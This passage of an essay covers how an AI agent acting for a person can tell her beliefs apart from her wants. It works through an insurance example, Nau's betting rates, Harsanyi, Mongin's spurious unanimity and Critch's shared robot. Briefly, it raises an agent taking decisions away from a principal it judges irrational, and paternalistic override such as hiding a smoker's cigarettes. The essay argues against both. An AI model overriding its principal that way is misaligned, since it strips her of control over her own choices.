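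A charitable agent can also mistake an error in the principal's beliefs for an unusual want. Suppose the wife is too optimistic. She believes her husband has a 90% chance of recovery, and money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. A charitable agent assumes that she believes the doctors' 20% and values money 36 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't. When it receives the reliable prognosis of 50%, it treats this as better than she expected and refuses the policy. But the prognosis is much worse than she expected, so the agent should buy the policy.

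An agent that assumed its principal already believed the agent's forecast would never correct her, because it would always find wants that made her choices right. Lewis's version is better because it assumes she has the beliefs we would have had in her place, without the agent's extra information. The agent can then correct mistakes that come from missing information, but not mistakes in how she reasoned from what she knew.

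Knowledge of other people can help with those. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. If studies showed that most people in the wife's position were too optimistic, an agent would have reason to think she was as well.

Too little charity is also dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent that thinks its principal is irrational has a reason to take decisions away from her, because it expects to satisfy her wants better than she would.

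### Doing without the split

Perhaps we can't find the right pair because there isn't one. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson thought that if several theories explain someone's behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which of them is right about her beliefs, not even one we lack the evidence to find.

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium*, similarly describe personal probabilities and utilities as inseparable. They use *risk-neutral probabilities*, the rates at which a person would bet small sums of money. The wife's risk-neutral probabilities, like her paid reports, reflect her odds multiplied by the relative value of money to her in the two outcomes, so her risk-neutral probability of recovery is 90% under every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits her choices.

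Nau shows that an agent can sometimes use new information without separating beliefs from utilities. Suppose the husband has a blood test that gives a bad result in 10% of patients who will recover and 90% of those who won't. His result is bad, so by Bayes' rule his odds of recovery are divided by nine.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of recovery before the test | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Odds of recovery after the test | 1 to 1 | 1 to 81 |
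| Value of money if he recovers, relative to paralysis | 1 | 81 |
| Betting odds after the test | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Her betting rate falls from 90% to 50% under both pairs. At that rate, the policy's gain of \$90,000 if her husband stays paralysed outweighs the loss of \$10,000 if he recovers, so the agent should buy it. The agent doesn't need to know what she believed, but the method requires that she can't influence the test and that she doesn't care about its result once she knows whether he has recovered.

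The prognosis of 50% divided pairs A and B because it replaces her belief, while the test result adds to it. An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by using the evidence behind a forecast instead of the forecast. But the agent then keeps her earlier belief, including any mistakes in it. If she was far too pessimistic, the agent can't correct that without knowing how pessimistic she was.

This is also the main objection to the view that there is no fact about what she believes. If that view were right, there would also be no fact about whether she was too pessimistic, or whether her agent should buy the insurance after a reliable prognosis. That is hard to accept if she would tell us without hesitation that she expects her husband to stay paralysed.

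### Probability as a degree of caring

Some researchers in *agent foundations*, the study of what it is for any agent to have beliefs and goals, take a related view. In *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, Demski starts from the fact that rotating the graph of probability against probability times utility, within limits, doesn't change a person's preferences. The choice of which direction on the graph to call probability is therefore partly arbitrary.

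Demski suggests that we might think of probability as a "caring measure", meaning how much a person cares about how things go in each possible world. One reader reports sometimes making career decisions using probabilities that assume their own work will save the world, which makes AI alignment look more solvable. This may be a sensible way to choose a project, since the choice matters most in the worlds where the work makes a difference. But it would be a bad way to bet on whether anyone will solve alignment.

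The caring view can account for evidence like the blood test. When a person learns that $E$ is true, she compares "$X$ and $E$" with "$Y$ and $E$" instead of $X$ with $Y$. All the pairs that fit her preferences already rank these two in the same order.

Forecasts are harder for the caring view to explain. If the wife's 90% only measures how much she cares about the world in which her husband recovers, a doctor's prognosis gives her no reason to change it. If it is partly a prediction, she should change that part, but we can't work out from the caring view how large that part is. Another reader points out that the physicist E. T. Jaynes justified probabilities by requiring beliefs to be consistent with one another, without starting from utilities. We can also check predictions against what happens, whereas how much someone cares about a possible world can't turn out to be inaccurate.

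### Accepting more than choices

In everyday life, we learn what people believe by listening to them, asking for their reasons and using what we know about human psychology. We can also test constant utility this way. Baccelli explains that Savage could only assume it because no choice among acts can express it, but the wife's answers to hypothetical questions about money can.

It can also help to know how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a full house that only four tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. If an agent playing for her knew that Bob had a weak hand, it should call in the first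 case and fold in the second. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

But this works only if the parts of the code mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no such labels. Speech has a similar problem, because what a person says is part of her behaviour and so is already included in her policy. An honest person and a liar may say the same words, so we need a normative assumption before we can take her at her word. People's accounts of themselves can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which the order of questions changed what people said about their values, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

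Still, the assumption that people usually mean what they say is less demanding than the alternatives, and we often know when to doubt it. For example, the wife has a reason to mislead her husband's employer but little reason to mislead an agent that buys insurance for her.

### Cases that divide the answers

Suppose again that the doctors told the wife 20% and she says 10% when her agent asks. The table shows what each approach recommends.

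| Situation | Constant utility | Charity about her beliefs | No split | Asking her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly cheaper policy, no news | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| The bad blood test | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| The 50% prognosis | Buy | Refuse | No answer | Refuse |
| The employer wants to know what she believes | 90% | 20% | No answer | 10% |

The approaches give different results only when the agent replaces her belief with its own or someone else wants to know what she believes. If the agent has evidence like the blood test and no reason to think her earlier belief was badly wrong, it can use her betting rates without further assumptions. Otherwise, it should ask her what she believes and give her answer the most weight, unless she has a reason to mislead it. If it can't ask, charity is a reasonable first guess, especially about things she sees often. It should assume constant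 utility only if her circumstances suggest she has no stake.

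## Acting when several belief–utility pairs remain

Even after an agent has asked its principal what she believes, several belief–utility pairs may still fit the evidence, for example because her answer was vague or the agent has reason to doubt it. The agent should first check whether the remaining pairs lead to different actions in the decision it faces. If they do, it should look for a question she can easily answer that would settle which action to take. It should choose without an answer only if there is no such question.

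### Checking whether the ambiguity matters

Economists face a similar problem when they predict how people will respond to a new policy. Several sets of rewards fit past behaviour, but these sometimes lead to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out when this happens in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*.

| What changes | Do all the rewards that fit give the same prediction? |
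|---|---|
| An action's payoff rises or falls by a known amount | Yes |
| An option disappears, but the possible situations stay the same | Yes |
| An action's payoff rises or falls by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions |
| The chances of what happens next | Generally not |

For example, suppose a firm pays 3 to enter a market and recovers 2 by selling its equipment when it leaves. If we ignore discounting, an analyst who assumes the firm recovers nothing can fit the same behaviour by assuming it pays only 1 to enter. The analyst will correctly predict the effect of giving each new firm a grant of 1.5. But if the government instead pays half the entry cost, the analyst will calculate that the subsidy is worth 0.5 to the firm, when it is actually worth 1.5.

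Kalouptsidi and colleagues also compared two models of how US landowners choose between crops and other land uses. The models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in fertilizer taxes.

The last row of the table covers an agent with a better forecast than its principal's, because the forecast replaces the probabilities she had in mind. The agent can adapt to a new fee or a cancelled train more confidently than it can act on news she hasn't heard. Even when all the rewards predict the same choice, they may imply different amounts by which she would be better off.

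If the agent can't identify the best act, it may still be able to rule some acts out. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how far an observer can rule out choices when predicting what an AI system will do. In their example, a medical system knows exactly how well two treatments work. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of earlier patients had naturally. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier results. In one, the first treatment would now work for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer doesn't know which model the system uses and so can't predict its choice.

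The observer could do better if the new situation were closer to the old one. Suppose 90% of earlier patients had this blood pressure. Of all patients, 80% had it and did well on the first treatment, while 40% had it and did well on the second. In the worst case for the first treatment, it fails for the other 10% of patients and the second works for all of them. The first treatment still works more often, for 80% of patients compared with 50%. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out anything.

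### Asking a question that separates the pairs

Suppose the paralysed man's prognosis is a 50% chance of recovery, and his wife's agent considers pairs A and B equally likely. Under pair A, she thought he had a 90% chance of recovery, and buying the insurance policy is now worth as much to her as receiving $40,000 if he stays paralysed. Under pair B, she thought he had a 10% chance and money is worth far more to her if he recovers, so buying is worth −$360,000 on the same scale.

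A question is useful only if the pairs predict different answers and the answer could change what the agent does. Asking whether she would buy a slightly cheaper policy is useless because she would say yes under both pairs. Asking how much she wants her husband to recover might reveal a lot about her, but nothing that affects the insurance decision. Asking whether she thinks he is more likely than not to recover would distinguish between the pairs.

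If her answer is reliable, the agent will buy under pair A and refuse under pair B, which is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 on average. An agent that averaged over the pairs without asking would refuse, so the question is worth \$20,000. If we instead count in dollars received when he recovers, buying under pair B is worth only about −4.4. An agent that averaged would then buy without asking, and the question is worth about \$2,200 because it avoids that loss half the time. Both figures are far above the cost of a short conversation, so the agent can decide to ask without first choosing a unit.

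An unreliable answer is worth much less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her answer points to the wrong pair. If it points to pair A, buying is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 360 = 0, so the agent has no reason to stop refusing. In the other unit, the agent has no reason to stop buying even if the answer points to pair B. One such answer is therefore worth nothing in either unit. But two answers with unrelated errors are worth \$14,400 in the first unit and \$1,600 in the second, because when they agree there is only about a 1% chance that both are wrong. This is a good reason to ask her the questions about the drug trial, or the hypothetical question about money, as well as a direct question about her belief.

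If the agent is unsure about her attitude to risk, it could look at some of her choices instead of asking her to describe it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that people differ widely in how well they can state their preferences to an AI agent, and that information from their choices can help. Those experiments used choices under risk, where the odds are known, and the agent would need choices of the same kind.

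### Choosing without an answer

If the agent can't reach the wife, it could average over the two pairs, but the result would depend on the unit used to measure each utility.

| Unit | Buying under pair A | Buying under pair B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 if he recovers | 40 | −4.4 | 17.8 |
| \$1,000 if he stays paralysed | 40 | −360 | −160 |
| \$1,000 for certain, valued using her own beliefs | 40 | −40 | 0 |

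The agent should buy according to the first row, refuse according to the second, and toss a coin according to the third. In the third row, we divide the loss of 360 by 9 because, under pair B, a sure \$1,000 is worth 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9 times as much as \$1,000 is worth to her if he stays paralysed.

We can't learn from her choices which row is right, because each pair fits them equally well whatever unit we use for its utilities. Averaging requires us to compare how much a gain matters to the woman in pair A with how much a loss matters to the woman in pair B. This is as hard as comparing the utilities of two different people.

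*Minimax regret* chooses the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best act is smallest, so the agent doesn't have to say how likely each pair is. If the agent refuses and pair A is right, the shortfall is 40. If it buys and pair B is right, the shortfall is 4.4, 360 or 40, depending on the unit. The rule therefore gives the same three answers as averaging. If the insurer sold partial cover, the agent would buy 90% of the policy in the first unit, 10% in the second and 50% in the third.

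One rule that needs no unit is to depart from the default only if that is better under every remaining pair. The agent then keeps the default whenever the pairs disagree, so the wife would stay uninsured if she had no policy and insured if she had one that renewed automatically. This rule makes most sense when the default does little harm or the agent can soon reach her. If the insurer offers a policy that she can cancel for a full refund, the agent can buy it and leave the final decision to her.

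### Letting the principal decide

The agent can also tell the wife the prognosis and ask her what to do. If she accepts the 50% figure, she will want the policy under pair A and refuse it under pair B. The agent then doesn't need a common unit for comparing the two pairs' utilities or an opinion about which pair is right.

The agent has to give her the news as well as the decision, because with her old belief she is indifferent between buying and not buying, so her answer would be arbitrary. She also has to understand the news. If there is more than a 10% chance that she would make the wrong choice, an agent that averaged using either of the first two units in the table would do better to decide for her, though its decision would again depend on the unit. An agent using the third unit should let her decide unless she is more likely to be wrong than right.

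Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an agent that can act, do nothing or defer to a person. They allow the value of an outcome to her to depend on the state. They prove that the agent will always be willing to defer if she is rational. If she makes mistakes, it will defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. An agent that had settled on pair A would have no reason to consult her.

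They also point out that a person who has to choose between things she can't compare may choose differently on different days, and so look irrational. The agent should therefore let the wife say she can't decide, instead of treating a forced answer as a firm preference.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests for a related habit in AI assistants by giving them a long message that contains one false statement and no request, then checking whether they correct the error. The benchmark counts a correction as support for the user's control over her own life, because a misinformed person may act against her own goals.

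### Whose beliefs should the agent use?

An agent that packs an umbrella every morning can't discuss every forecast with its principal, so it has to decide whether to act on her beliefs or its own.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that what matters is a person's true preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. On this view, the agent should combine the principal's wants with the best available information. The walker wants to stay comfortable, and she wants an umbrella only because she expects rain. If the agent knows it won't rain, carrying the umbrella won't make her more comfortable.

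It is harder to apply this idea when we can't tell whether someone is mistaken. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI system should help a person smoke if she does so only because she wrongly thinks it barely affects her health. Suppose the true chance of a serious illness is 20%, and the illness would be as bad for her as losing 100. Two smokers both consider smoking worth 5 overall:

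| | Pleasure of smoking | Chance of illness she believes in | Value of smoking at the true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed smoker | 10 | 5% | −10 |
| Informed smoker | 25 | 20% | 5 |

An agent using Harsanyi's standard would help the first smoker stop and let the second continue. But if the agent assumed that nobody who knew the risk would smoke, it would treat the second smoker's pleasure as a mistake and override her informed choice.

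People who choose for others often make this kind of error. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which they tended to impose their own preferences. In one, people willing to share their own data tended to believe that others wanted to share theirs too. An agent's designers could likewise build in their own tastes by deciding which choices count as errors.

An agent can also be paternalistic even when it is right about the facts. The misinformed smoker may want to make her own decisions, including bad ones, and may resent an agent that hides her cigarettes. The agent can respect this by telling her about the risk. If she then stops, it has corrected a belief without overruling her. If she carries on, she may like smoking more than the agent assumed, but she may also doubt the risk figure or find it hard to quit.

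Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, points out that someone may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for her on the whole. So correcting a person's beliefs to serve her wants doesn't entitle an agent to replace those wants with its own idea of what is good for her.

An agent can reasonably use its own forecasts for small, frequent decisions if its principal has agreed to this in advance. For large decisions it should tell her first, especially if it would be acting against what she has said she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a lower minimum, that a system should not worsen the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This minimum rules out reassuring a smoker to keep her happy, but it doesn't require the agent to correct her. The paper also advises caution where reliable evidence is scarce.

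### Principals who agree for opposite reasons

Under the *Pareto principle* in economics, an agent that works for a family, a company or a country should do what its principals want if they all want the same thing. But they may agree only because their beliefs and their wants both differ, in ways that cancel out. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it by bringing in foreign goods and customs. The rest want to keep the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because the two groups want it for opposite reasons.

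*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Suppose each values winning at 1, losing at −3 and not fighting at 0, and each is 90% sure that he will win. Each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 from the duel, so both want it. But a man with these utilities should fight only if his chance of winning is above 75%, and they can't both have a chance that high. Whatever the true chances are, their expected utilities add up to −2.

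Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by limiting the Pareto principle to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that society should then use a weighted average of people's beliefs and, separately, a weighted average of their utilities. With equal weights, the duellists' average belief gives each man an even chance of winning, and their average utility is −1 whoever wins, so there should be no duel.

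*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a less demanding test. A deal passes if there is a single belief that, if everyone held it, would make them all want the deal. The duel fails, but an investment can pass even if people disagree about its chances. Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making \$10 million. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to risk \$1 million for half the profit. Agnes gains if the company succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, and Barry gains on average if the chance is above one in six, so both would still want the deal if they agreed on any chance above that.

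The agent can apply this test without knowing what people believe, but it must know what they want. That is a problem if their choices fit several belief–utility pairs. In another of the 2013 examples, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than \$100 a barrel next year. Ann puts the chance at two thirds and Bill at one third, so their deal fails the test.

However, Ann and Bill would make the same deal if they both thought the chance was one half, but Ann had a long drive to work and Bill worked for an oil company. Money could then be worth twice as much to Ann if oil is expensive and twice as much to Bill if it is cheap. The deal would insure them both, and would pass. An agent that saw only the deal could not tell the two cases apart. Mongin sets this complication aside by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state.

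Agreement about beliefs can mislead an agent too. Mongin describes an urn with few white balls. Suppose a tenth are white, and two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Each reports a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, so averaging their reports also gives 10%. But each would report this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer who knows the set-up can work out that the total is two, and therefore even.

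*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the limited Pareto principle can require society to follow a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know. An agent should therefore ask its principals for their evidence as well as their probabilities and, with their permission, share that evidence among them. If each duellist learned how confident the other was, one of them might back down.

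Sharing evidence may not remove every disagreement, and no formula for combining the remaining preferences satisfies everyone. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) studies people who are unsure which probabilities to use. It proves that a planner who always respects unanimity must ignore somebody's preferences unless there is one set of probabilities that they all consider most plausible. A small difference in what they find most plausible is enough to cause this.

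### Building one agent for people with different beliefs

Two people who buy a robot together might not care whether an outsider approves of their reasons. They want a robot that neither could improve for themselves without making it worse for the other. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out how such a robot would behave. After it observes $o$, it chooses the action $a$ that maximises

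$$w_1 P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o,a] + w_2 P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o,a]$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights the two people agreed on, $P_1(o)$ is the probability that the first person gave to the observation $o$, and $E_1[U_1 \mid o,a]$ is how well she expects to do given that observation and the robot's action $a$. The robot judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It also gives more weight to the wants of whoever predicted its observations better.

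In Critch's example, Alice and Bob's robot has to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake, both get 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With equal starting weights, a robot that follows the formula uses the second policy.

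If Alice and Bob shared the same beliefs, their weights would never change, and the robot would maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi recommended such a sum for combining people's preferences. Critch shows that using fixed weights leaves at least one of Alice and Bob worse off when their beliefs differ as they do here.

But the cake policy also fails the test for spurious unanimity, because Alice should prefer it to a split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. Critch describes the policy as a way of settling a bet. Whether to build such a robot depends on whether we want to carry out an agreement between two informed adults or decide for them what would be good for both.

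The robot doesn't need to separate Alice's beliefs from her wants to follow this policy. Her preferences would also fit a belief that red has a 50% chance, if cake were worth nine times as much to her when the robot sees red as when it doesn't. The robot would act the same way, because the formula uses only the product of probability and utility. But the policy would not be a bet in that case, because the cake would go to whoever valued it more at the time. As with a single principal, the agent needs the separation when it replaces someone's beliefs with its own or has to judge whether an agreement is spurious.

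Critch's result also has practical limits. It assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. It doesn't determine the starting weights, and a robot that served only Alice would meet the condition too. Alice or Bob might lie about their beliefs to get more from the robot.

### What a goal specification should record

An agent that stores only its conclusion, such as "the principal finds this policy worth \$10,000", can't tell what to change when it receives a new forecast. It should store the parts of that conclusion separately. If the wife's answers support pair B, her agent's record might look like this.

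| What to record | The wife's case |
|---|---|
| Her choices, and what she knew when she made them | She was indifferent to paying \$10,000 for cover of \$100,000, and had not seen the prognosis |
| What she believes, and how the agent found out | A 10% chance of recovery, from an unpaid answer and the questions about the drug trial |
| What she wants, with the unit | \$1 if he recovers is worth as much to her as \$81 if he stays paralysed |
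| The assumptions behind these figures | She has no reason to mislead the agent, and cares about the drug only because it affects his recovery |
| The range that still fits | A belief between 6% and 17.5% |
| When the agent may use its own forecasts | For medical facts, after telling her |
| What to do if the best act is still unclear | Ask again, and buy only a policy that she can cancel |

When the prognosis arrives, the agent replaces the 10% with 50% and leaves her wants as they are. If she later says that money would matter less to her after his recovery than she had thought, the agent changes the 81 and keeps the prognosis. If it learns that she cares about the drug's side effects, it has to measure her belief again.

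An agent with several principals should keep a separate record for each, including the evidence behind that principal's beliefs. If it recorded only that both duellists wanted to fight, it would leave out that each expected to win.
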